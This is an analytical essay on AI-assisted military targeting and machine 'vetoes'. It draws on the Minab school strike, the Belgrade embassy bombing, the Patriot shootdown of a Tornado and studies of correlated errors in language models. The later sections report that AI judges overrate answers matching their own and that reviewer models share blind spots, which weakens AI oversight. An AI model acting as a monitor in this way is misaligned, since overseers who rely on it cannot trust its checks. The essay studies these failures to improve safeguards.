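A US Air Force test gives a fairly clear example of misreading. According to a 2021 Defense One article, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. When it then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only about 25 percent of the time. A general said it had been trained on the wrong data. The new sensor data may well have been good enough to identify the missiles, so a second program trained on overhead views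 could have caught many of the errors.

The published detection rates for Maven are several years old and don't separate misreadings from errors caused by poor evidence. In March 2026 Katie Livingstone reported in Air Force Times that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. If the analysts and the software worked from the same images, at least some of Maven's errors were misreadings, because the analysts read those images correctly. The 16 percent that the analysts got wrong may include images that nobody could have read correctly.

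Conditions on the ground also affected Maven's accuracy. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hindered it. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's history of Project Maven, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The people were presumably still visible, so a model trained on jungle scenes could probably have done better. Thick cloud, by contrast, removes information from the image that no amount of training can restore.

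Maven has changed a great deal since then, and these figures measure how well it detected objects, so they do not show how often the current version would mistake a school for a barracks.

### A thousand old records

Outdated records are a known danger in targeting. People briefed on preliminary findings about the Minab strike told CNN that its coordinates came from outdated intelligence, according to Air Force Times. A second reader of the same outdated records can do little to catch the error.

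Suppose a target database lists a thousand sites as naval facilities, based on images taken seven years ago. Every entry was correct at the time, but 30 of the sites have since become civilian. Nothing in the records distinguishes these 30 from the other 970, and a recommender proposes all thousand as targets.

A veto that reads only the records can't tell the 30 from the 970, because their records are identical regardless of what now stands at each site. It can hold every site, hold none or pick some at random. Another veto, given a fresh image of each site, recognises 90 percent of the civilian sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the military ones.

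| Veto | Civilian sites caught, of 30 | Lawful targets blocked, of 970 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old record only, holds none | 0 | 0 |
| Old record only, holds half at random | 15 | 485 |
| Old record only, holds all | 30 | 970 |
| Fresh image | 27 | 49 |

The veto without fresh images would have to hold about 900 sites to catch 27 civilian ones, and the other 873 would be lawful targets. The veto with fresh images holds about 76 sites, more than a third of them civilian, so an officer who reviews its holds will often find a real mistake. If the veto without fresh images held 76 sites at random, it would catch about two of the 30 civilian sites.

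Adding more vetoes that read the same records does not help either. AI models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so several vetoes may look like several opinions. Suppose ten vetoes each independently block a random tenth of the sites, and any one of them can stop a strike. Together they block about 65 percent of the civilian sites (about 20 of 30), but also the same share of the lawful targets (about 632).

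Dietrich and List also show that a jury of any size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the standard is stricter than the evidence can support. Each record in the example makes it 97 percent likely that the site is still military. If a commander requires 99 percent, no number of readers can reach that level from the record alone. The command should then not strike without other evidence.

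### The age of a record

A designer could rightly reply that the age of a record is also evidence, so a veto can hold every entry older than some limit. A recommender that ignores the date has misread the record, and a veto that checks the date can correct that error.

Suppose the same database lists another 4,000 naval facilities with images from the past year, and only four of these have become civilian. A veto could then catch 30 of the 34 outdated entries, without a new sensor or AI, by holding every entry more than five years old, which is a fifth of the database.

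But the age limit also blocks 970 lawful targets, because an old entry can still be correct. Somebody still has to look at the held sites. If the veto with fresh images checks only the thousand old entries, it catches 27 of the 34 civilian sites, blocks 49 lawful targets and needs a fifth as many new images as a check of the whole database. An age limit is therefore most useful for deciding where to send satellites and drones.

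The limit also has to work under the pressure of a campaign. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, so a command that put a thousand old entries on hold could be delaying a full day's strikes. If it could not get new images quickly, its officers would probably start to override the holds.

Dates can also mislead, because a database may store when someone last edited an entry instead of when someone last looked at the site. Correcting the spelling of a place name would then make a seven-year-old identification look new.

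### Where two systems can share evidence

The targeting system and the veto can share a sensor. If both read the same drone video and the drone's position data are 200 metres out, both will put the target in the wrong place. Separate sensors would remove this particular problem.

The same weather can impair separate sensors. One layer of cloud can hide a site from both a satellite camera and a drone camera, and an infrared camera often shows little more. Radar passes through most cloud, but its images show less of what distinguishes a school from a barracks.

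Weather reports are often available, but software does not always use them. Breaking Defense (2025) covered a US Air Force experiment in which AI tools produced strike plans about 400 times as fast as people did, though not all the plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general in charge gives the example of a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. A veto that read the weather report could catch this error. It could also hold any identification that relied on images taken through haze or on an old database entry.

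Deception has a similar effect to bad weather, except that an opponent chooses when and where to use it. Decoys and disguise change the evidence before either system receives it. If both systems use the same kind of sensor, a disguise that works on one will probably work on the other, and their agreement will make officers more confident in the wrong answer.

The targeting system and the veto may also read the same fused picture. More than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven's, GZERO Media (2026) reports from an interview with Manson. However many feeds are combined, a veto that receives only the merged result may get little more than a position and a label. Suppose radar detects a row of large vehicles, and a camera shows that they are yellow buses. If the fusion software labels them a vehicle convoy, a veto that reads only the label cannot see the color. A veto with its own access to the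 camera feed might recognise a school run.

Fusion also makes errors harder to trace. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that complex systems have many such common connections between components, so it may not be clear which component has gone wrong. People could check the original feeds, but Manson told GZERO Media that targeting now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

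At one further level, the systems share a database, and at another, one system's output becomes the other's input. The second arrangement can be hard to spot, as when a veto uses the recommender's confidence score to decide which targets need a closer look. The experimental Air Force program reported 90 percent confidence but was right a quarter of the time, so a veto that relied on its scores would have let most of its errors through.

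### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The best-documented failure at both levels happened long before Maven. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

The CIA had proposed the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency as a target. It had the street address but not the coordinates, and none of the three maps its staff consulted showed the building. An intelligence officer tried to locate it with a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate position, and mistakenly picked the embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

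Reviewers then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with the information a mapping analyst had put into a database. Tenet called this a circular process. The coordinates matched, but that could not reveal that the original location was wrong.

Staff also searched for embassies, hospitals, schools and other protected sites near the target, essentially the same search that a Collateral Concern Check performs today. They checked several databases and found nothing, because every database that listed the embassy still had it at the address it had left in 1996, about four miles away.

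Tenet added that the intelligence agencies built these databases to catalogue targets, and gave embassies relatively little attention because they were not targets. This is a serious problem for any veto that reads a target database, because the veto needs accurate records of protected sites, but an organisation short of staff will update its records of enemy bases first.

US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered the address into the databases. An intelligence officer who had heard about the nomination by chance remembered that the supply headquarters was a block away from the proposed target. He called the task force in Naples three days before the bombing. On the day of the bombing, he called again and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. The participants remember the conversation differently, and officers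 in Europe thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target.

This officer came closest to stopping the strike, but he had no power to impose a hold. Relying on his own memory instead of the shared records, he doubted that the building was the intended target, though he never suspected that it was an embassy. A well-founded doubt of that kind is reason enough for a veto to impose a hold, even when the building's true identity is unknown.

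### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

Separate evidence does not always help. Late on 22 March 2003 (GMT), a US Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery had checked the aircraft with a signal quite different from the one that raised the alarm.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot's radar tracked the Tornado as it began its descent. The Tornado's flight profile fitted the computer's very broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer with a code. The battery received no reply, and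 the crew fired.

The battery's equipment for Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado's was not, probably because of a power failure that did not show up in the cockpit. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement.

The IFF check could protect an aircraft only if the aircraft replied. A friendly aircraft with broken equipment would be as silent as an enemy missile, so the check gave it no protection. The Patriot computer even counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. An engineer might still reasonably have expected the radar classification and the IFF check to fail independently, because a power failure does not make an aircraft descend like a missile.

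The lack of an IFF reply was also weak evidence that an aircraft or missile was an enemy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the IFF equipment had failed on only one flight in a thousand, 41 friendly flights would have sent no reply, more than four for each of those engagements. The real failure rate was probably higher, because the board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already shown this.

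The battery also could not see the wider air picture, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States and it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. According to the Ministry of Defence, the lack of this equipment may also have made it harder to obtain the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The missing equipment may therefore have weakened two further safeguards, which would make it what nuclear engineers call a coupling factor.

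The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that operators of air defence systems need to know such weaknesses and be able to question what the system shows them. A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F-18 during the same invasion, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18 percent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine missiles in 11 engagements.

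The designers had a reason not to require proof that a missile was hostile, since holding fire against a real threat could have killed the crew. A strike on a fixed building is rarely that urgent, so a targeting veto can treat a lack of evidence as a reason to look further. When it finds no sign of a school, there may be no school, or the school may be missing from the list, or cloud may have covered the image. In Belgrade, satellite images showed no flags or seals on the embassy, and nobody took this as a reason to look further.

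The choice matters even for a veto with good evidence of its own. Among the thousand naval facilities, suppose cloud hides 200 sites from the fresh images, including six of the 30 civilian ones. If the veto lets the hidden sites through, it catches about 22 civilian sites and blocks 39 lawful targets. If it holds them instead, it catches about 28 and blocks about 233. Most of the additional blocks would end when the sky cleared, if the strikes could wait that long.

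## The Minab school strike and the checks added afterwards

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. According to unnamed officials, a US intelligence analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but this information never reached the target database. An AI veto that relied only on that database would have had no basis for rejecting the target, but one with access to recent images or the school's own website might have stopped the strike.

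*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its investigation by 26 November. Anyone can check the satellite images and the names of the dead, but most of what outsiders know about the targeting process comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### The strike and its death toll

Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same two figures, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered an earlier count of 168 deaths to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the number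 higher, at about 180. Iranian officials put it at 175, which Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* gives as the toll for Minab that day.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The UN mission concluded that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, and found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime. The State Department did not consider the mission's report credible, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) in Crust News, a small partisan outlet.

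The US military had evidence of what had happened almost immediately, AP (2026) found. By 5 March, an initial internal inquiry had pointed to US forces (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A formal investigation followed, and CENTCOM received its findings in April. One official told CNN that the later delay came from a need to look further into failures that went back years, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Another official told CNN that there had been no detailed analysis and that CENTCOM had blocked others from looking into the strike, according to Crust News. Readers may therefore disagree about how thorough the report is, even when it appears.

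### A warning in an unlinked tool

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters found that the school had also been online for years, with a local business listing and a website showing dozens of photographs of the children.

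The US target database still listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises, in 2019 an analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. An unnamed US official gave reporters a similar account of the analyst's finding. Outsiders do not know what the reviewers consulted. If they all started from the same entry and looked no further, several reviews would have been little more likely than one to catch the error.

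The database has well-known weaknesses. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and during the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, is supposed to replace it with an automated system called MARS, which is years behind schedule. When reporters asked about these problems, a spokesperson for the agency referred only in general terms to the thorough work of its analysts.

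The agency had also not made Iran's navy a priority, concentrating instead on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). Tenet had described a similar neglect of embassy records after the Belgrade bombing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

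According to the New York Times, the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it may already have contained evidence of the school, because an image from about 2019 would be newer than both the entrances and the play area. An analyst noticed those changes that year. A second reader who compared such an image with the label "naval facility" could have caught the mistake without any new evidence.

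The clinic next door, where a pharmacy technician died in the strike, was probably harder to recognise. The walls separating it from the surrounding buildings date from 2022, so an image from 2019 could not have shown them. Software that read the old image perfectly might have saved the school but still mistaken the clinic for part of the base. Outsiders can't be sure of either point without the image, but the difference between the two buildings shows why investigators should record which evidence each reviewer saw.

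### Safeguards that relied on the same record

Preckshot's method for reactors can also be applied to Minab, by assuming that the database entry was wrong and asking what could still have stopped the strike. At least four safeguards might have stopped it.

The first check was a rule about old data. According to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the New York Times report, when the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is older, officers should verify the target with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite images. A current image would probably have revealed a school, so either nobody made this check or it failed.

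The next safeguard was vetting, which is optional. CENTCOM reviewed targets before its operations against Iran, but it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process for this target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that a commander skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but that is a claim about normal practice and doesn't establish what happened.

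People would also have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to the former military officials in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they noticed anything odd, they would normally have requested a further review by image-analysis software, which can detect changes between satellite photographs taken at different times. Nobody has established whether they requested one here.

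The military therefore already had a machine check that could have drawn on better evidence, but it ran only if a person first became suspicious. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The same stale record could mislead the reviewers and so prevent the machine check from running. A machine veto can avoid this problem if it runs on every target, or if something other than a reviewer's doubt triggers it, such as the age of the record.

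The remaining safeguard was a group of specialists who looked for civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Bloomberg's sources, civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) says the programme had hired about 166 people. It also cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

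The specialists might have missed the school too. But they would have started by asking where the civilians were, whereas the target file was based on what the enemy had built there. A search for schools in Minab could have led them to the website without using the target database.

### The dispute over AI's role

Albergotti's sources blame the human analysts who maintained the intelligence on the compound, a fixed site that was probably on a list CENTCOM had compiled over decades. They say the analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and missed or failed to record public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in more information than the current human-led process, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

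Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the internal review, give AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes, they said that the Maven Smart System included the site among its recommended targets for the first day and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. The system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, lists the failures as outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

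According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That was his own assessment, but in Bloomberg's account, too, Maven informed a decision made by people.

Reports also differ on the role of Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic that was used inside Maven. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but is used with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

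Most of these statements are compatible. Analysts could have left a wrong entry in the database, Maven could have read the entry correctly and recommended the site, and officers could have approved it too readily. Palantir could then truthfully deny a software fault because the program worked as intended, even though its nomination would have been wrong.

Albergotti's view that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake is true only of a system with access to the right evidence. A program that searches the web for every target might well have found the school. Maven apparently did not find it, although it could process far more data than any analyst. Investigators would have to publish Maven's logs for the site to settle how much the software contributed. The logs could show whether Maven compiled the evidence for the target or only gave a high rank to an entry that people had put on a list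 years before.

### What changed in Maven

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike, The Yeshiva World reported in September. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own, so these changes add warnings for people to consider, and no machine veto that can hold a strike. Whether each one would have helped in Minab depends on the evidence it uses:

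| Reported change | Does it add evidence? | What it could have done in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Maven reassesses the intelligence behind a target and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian | Only if it looks beyond the database entry | Spotted the play area, if it had an image from 2017 or later |
| Maven flags anomalies and inconsistencies | No, it compares sources it already has | Overlooked the analyst's note, as long as the note stayed in an unlinked tool |
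| Analysts receive more open-source (publicly available) intelligence | Yes | Found the school's website or business listing |
| Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets | Yes, if they obtain new images | Little, if they only reread the file, as earlier reviewers may have done |

Rereading the file might have been enough to identify the school, if the file included the seven-year-old image. Maven would probably have needed newer information to identify the clinic.

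The open sources are the most promising addition. A school puts up a website to reach parents, so errors on it are largely independent of errors in a military database. But a village school may have no website, and a veto that treats the lack of one as proof of military use would repeat the Patriot battery's error with the silent Tornado. An armed group could also put up a website for a fake school to protect a weapons store. Holding the strike to check a new image would handle both problems better than an automatic decision based on the web.

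If Maven uses the new sources when it draws up its recommendations, it will propose fewer schools, which is good for civilians. But the schools it still proposes will tend to have no website or a misleading one, and a veto that relies on the same web search will miss most of them. Using a source to improve the recommender therefore makes it less useful as separate evidence for the veto.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database, so officers have to heed its warning every time the same target comes up. Suppose it flags a clinic on Monday and an officer drops the target. On Thursday, another planner asks for naval facilities and the clinic comes up again, because the database still lists it as one. If officers heed each warning 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that the clinic gets through at least once in five lists is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.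 Staff who draft the no-strike list by searching the database for medical facilities will also miss the clinic, and other software that reads the database may not display Maven's warning.

Letting Maven rewrite the entries would remove this problem, but if it wrongly changed a school to a barracks, every system that used the database would receive the error, including any veto. It would be safer to send each warning to an analyst, who would have to correct the entry or explain why it should stand within a fixed time. Shanahan's account suggests that the military has too few people to do this.

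### Whether to join the databases

After the Minab strike, some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they hoped to reduce errors by connecting the military's digital systems and adding more AI. For example, software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer discrepancies to a person. The analyst's note is a strong argument for connecting systems, because the military had paid for the correct information but kept it where the people choosing targets did not see it.

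Crootof argues that AI lets bad data produce bad results at unprecedented speed and scale, and makes people more confident in those results. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions. If AI only copies what the military already does, it can speed up that kind of error. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, warned in the same article that design flaws can easily have outsized effects when machines combine so much of the intelligence.

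Experience partly supports the sceptics. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early US military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. That study covered a much older version of the technology, so we can infer little from it about what a better-designed check could do today.

Both sides can be right, because two databases can be joined in different ways. Suppose the target database wrongly lists 30 schools as naval facilities, and analysts' notes in another tool correctly identify 18 of them as schools. The notes also wrongly describe five other schools as military, though the database lists those five correctly. In this simplified example, the recommender and the veto both read their records correctly. The recommender proposes every site that its records list as military, and the veto holds any site that at least one of its own records lists as civilian.

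| What the two systems read | Wrong nominations | Missed blocks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both read only the database | 30 | 30 |
| The recommender reads the database, the veto reads both sources | 30 | 12 |
| Both read a merged record in which the database entry prevails | 30 | 30 |
| Both read a merged record in which the analyst's note prevails | 17 | 17 |
| The recommender reads that merged record, the veto reads both original sources | 17 | 12 |

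Giving the veto access to the notes saves 18 schools, which is the benefit supporters of a merger have in mind. But a merger saves none if it keeps the database entry whenever the notes disagree with it, because the information in the notes is still lost even though they are now in the same system as the database.

If the notes override the database instead, the recommender's wrong nominations fall from 30 to 17. Five of the 17 are new, because errors in the notes now reach the recommender. The veto misses all 17 because it reads the same merged record. This is the spread of bad data that the sceptics fear, but civilians are still better off than with the database alone.

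The last arrangement does best. The recommender uses the merged record, while the veto sees what each source originally contained and holds the target when the two disagree. It catches the five new errors, because the database still lists those sites as schools. Officers also have only five holds on schools to deal with, instead of the 18 they would have if the recommender used the database alone, so they may take each one more seriously.

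Engineers can therefore link databases without merging their contents. For each site, the system would have to keep every conflicting entry, with its date and origin, even after choosing one for the recommender to use. The origin matters because one list may have copied its entry from another, in which case the veto should count the two as one piece of evidence.

Preserving every conflict will also produce false blocks, because some notes will be wrong about lawful targets and old entries will disagree over spellings, coordinates and names. A command could let the veto ignore differences that don't affect whether a site is protected, and use new images to settle the rest.

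Neither source identifies the other 12 schools, so linking the two sources would not protect those schools. Someone would have to collect new evidence, such as a recent photograph or an aid organisation's list of schools, and give it to the veto before the strike. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

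## Errors shared through training data, base models and vendors

A veto may misclassify a school as a barracks even when it has its own recent photograph of the building, because it may have learned the same mistake in training as the recommender. Modern image and language models learn from examples, and developers often get those examples, or whole models, from the same few sources. An engineer who compares only the feeds and databases that the two systems use in operation will not find the shared mistake, because it lies inside the models.

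### How two systems learn the same mistake

An image model learns to recognise buildings from pictures usually labelled by people. Suppose two contractors license the same collection of 50,000 labelled compounds, in which most of the schools in converted barracks were marked as military. Both contractors' models will tend to learn to classify long blocks around a parade ground as military, even if their designs are quite different. A few random labelling errors would do little damage, because a model learns from the overall pattern, but consistent errors do much more because they become part of that pattern.

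The target database could itself supply such labels. A developer could cut out the satellite image at each site's coordinates and label it with the site's function code. Every site that has changed since its last review would be mislabeled. A veto trained on these images could repeat the database's typical errors even if it never reads the database in operation.

Developers can also collect their images separately and still omit the same things. If both photograph mostly large, modern schools, neither model will have been trained on a two-room village school with a mud wall, and both may classify it as whichever familiar category it most resembles. Maven's early models, for example, did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan. A second model trained on the same Afghan scenes would probably have had the same trouble in the Philippine jungle.

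Most developers who need a large model now start from a *base model*, which another company has trained on a huge general collection of text or images, and adapt it with a smaller set of their own examples. If the base model barely distinguishes a school dormitory from a barracks block, two models adapted from it may both fail to learn the difference, even with a few thousand extra examples each.

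Systems can also come to share errors when one is trained on another's outputs, which is tempting because a machine's labels cost much less than an analyst's. If the recommender labels the veto's training images, the veto learns the recommender's mistakes as correct answers. Training on officers' decisions can pass on errors less visibly. Suppose officers have rejected 60 of 200 wrong nominations and approved the other 140, and a developer treats every approved nomination as a confirmed target. The next version of each system then learns from 60 corrections and 140 confirmations of the same kinds of mistake.

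A supplier also defines its labels, and its instructions to labellers might count every police station or broadcasting tower as a military object. If it uses the same instructions for the recommender and the veto, the two will agree on every police station, and a test using the supplier's own labels will show no error.

### How often models share a wrong answer

Most direct measurements of shared errors come from language models, because companies release many of them and researchers can test them on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 71 models from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard, and 349 models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Both leaderboards use multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer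 when both were wrong.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| The same, if models picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both use the same base architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
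| Increase if both are well above average in accuracy | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above, and each figure in that row is the sum of three of the study's coefficients. On HELM, two very accurate models from different companies tended to share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face the order was reversed, and a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy. Neither leaderboard supports treating models' errors as independent just because the models come from different companies.

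The random rate is a low baseline, though. Question writers include plausible wrong answers, and people who don't know the right answer will often choose the same wrong one. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the effect of accuracy. If the key is wrong for 3 percent of the questions, those questions make up at most a tenth of the recorded errors of a model marked wrong on 30 percent, but they could be almost a third for a model marked wrong on 10 percent. Two good models will give the same answer to those questions because both are right.

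Some pairs of models shared wrong answers much more often than average. Two models from Meta, one of which extended the other's family to images, gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both erred, which was to be expected. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X v3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87 percent of the time when both erred, and both were wrong on about 22 percent of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so a buyer could choose them in order to have two vendors and in effect buy nearly the same model twice.

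To apply these numbers to a check, one has to separate two steps. A checker that answers each question itself, and accepts the other model's answer if it matches, will accept a wrong answer with probability

P(checker also errs | first model errs) × P(same wrong answer | both err)

Suppose a checker errs on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both err, the checker accepts 30 percent of the first model's wrong answers. If they chose their wrong answers at random on HELM, it would accept about 17 percent. A machine veto decides only whether a site may be protected, so its wrong answer always matches the recommender's, and it would accept the full 50 percent. The agreement rates in the table measure only how often wrong answers match, so they cannot be used to determine a veto's conditional miss rate.

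The same study also used models to judge one another's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer too. The effect was particularly strong for some models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. In targeting, a weak veto model could therefore wrongly block a strike on a lawful target that a better recommender had identified correctly.

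*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, published by Goel and colleagues the same year, introduced a finer measure of similarity. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the measure corrects for each model's accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities each model gives each option. If one model puts the chance that a compound is military at 51 percent and another puts it at 49, their verdicts differ, but a measure that uses the probabilities shows how close they were. Goel and colleagues, too, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves.

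Adding more models has the same limit. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm use a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms had decided independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. With language models, about 20 percent received none. Part of this gap does not reflect error, because all the firms offered the same job and some applicants were unsuitable for it. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one model also had a much lower chance of an interview at the other 19 firms than if the firms had decided independently.

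### Three forecasters and one correlation

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to predict the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. The error on each question was the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. Spiro concludes that the models work as "a single oracle with noise". Newer models have since replaced all three.

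That conclusion is stronger than an average correlation of 0.77 supports, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome and so move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who each drew a random number between 0 and 1 would have errors that correlate at 0.75. The models could therefore have reached their forecasts with a good deal of independence and still averaged 0.77.

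Other results in the study are better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their bias by topic also had a correlation of 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that the models learned human biases from their training text, although the comparison covers only five topics. Spiro lists overlapping text, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but did not test them.

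The cause of joint errors matters to a command deciding what to buy, but makes little difference to one that already owns both systems, because civilians die either way. If the errors come from overlapping training data, a model trained on different data may help. If they come from questions that nobody could have answered with the available information, another model will fail on them too.

### A second model as reviewer

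An experiment from October 2026 more closely resembles a veto, because the second model had to find mistakes in finished work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, took 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. Claude reviewed them in a fresh session, and so did three models from two other developers, for a total of 900 review sessions.

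In the main comparison, Claude's review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by Claude found only eight more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, it found 29 more, bringing the total to 85, or 57 percent.

Even so, the two models' misses overlapped more than they would have by chance. GPT-5.4 missed 57 percent of all the planted errors but 69 percent of those that Claude missed. Both models missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. The pair still did clearly better than Claude alone, but calculating the benefit from their separate miss rates would clearly overstate it.

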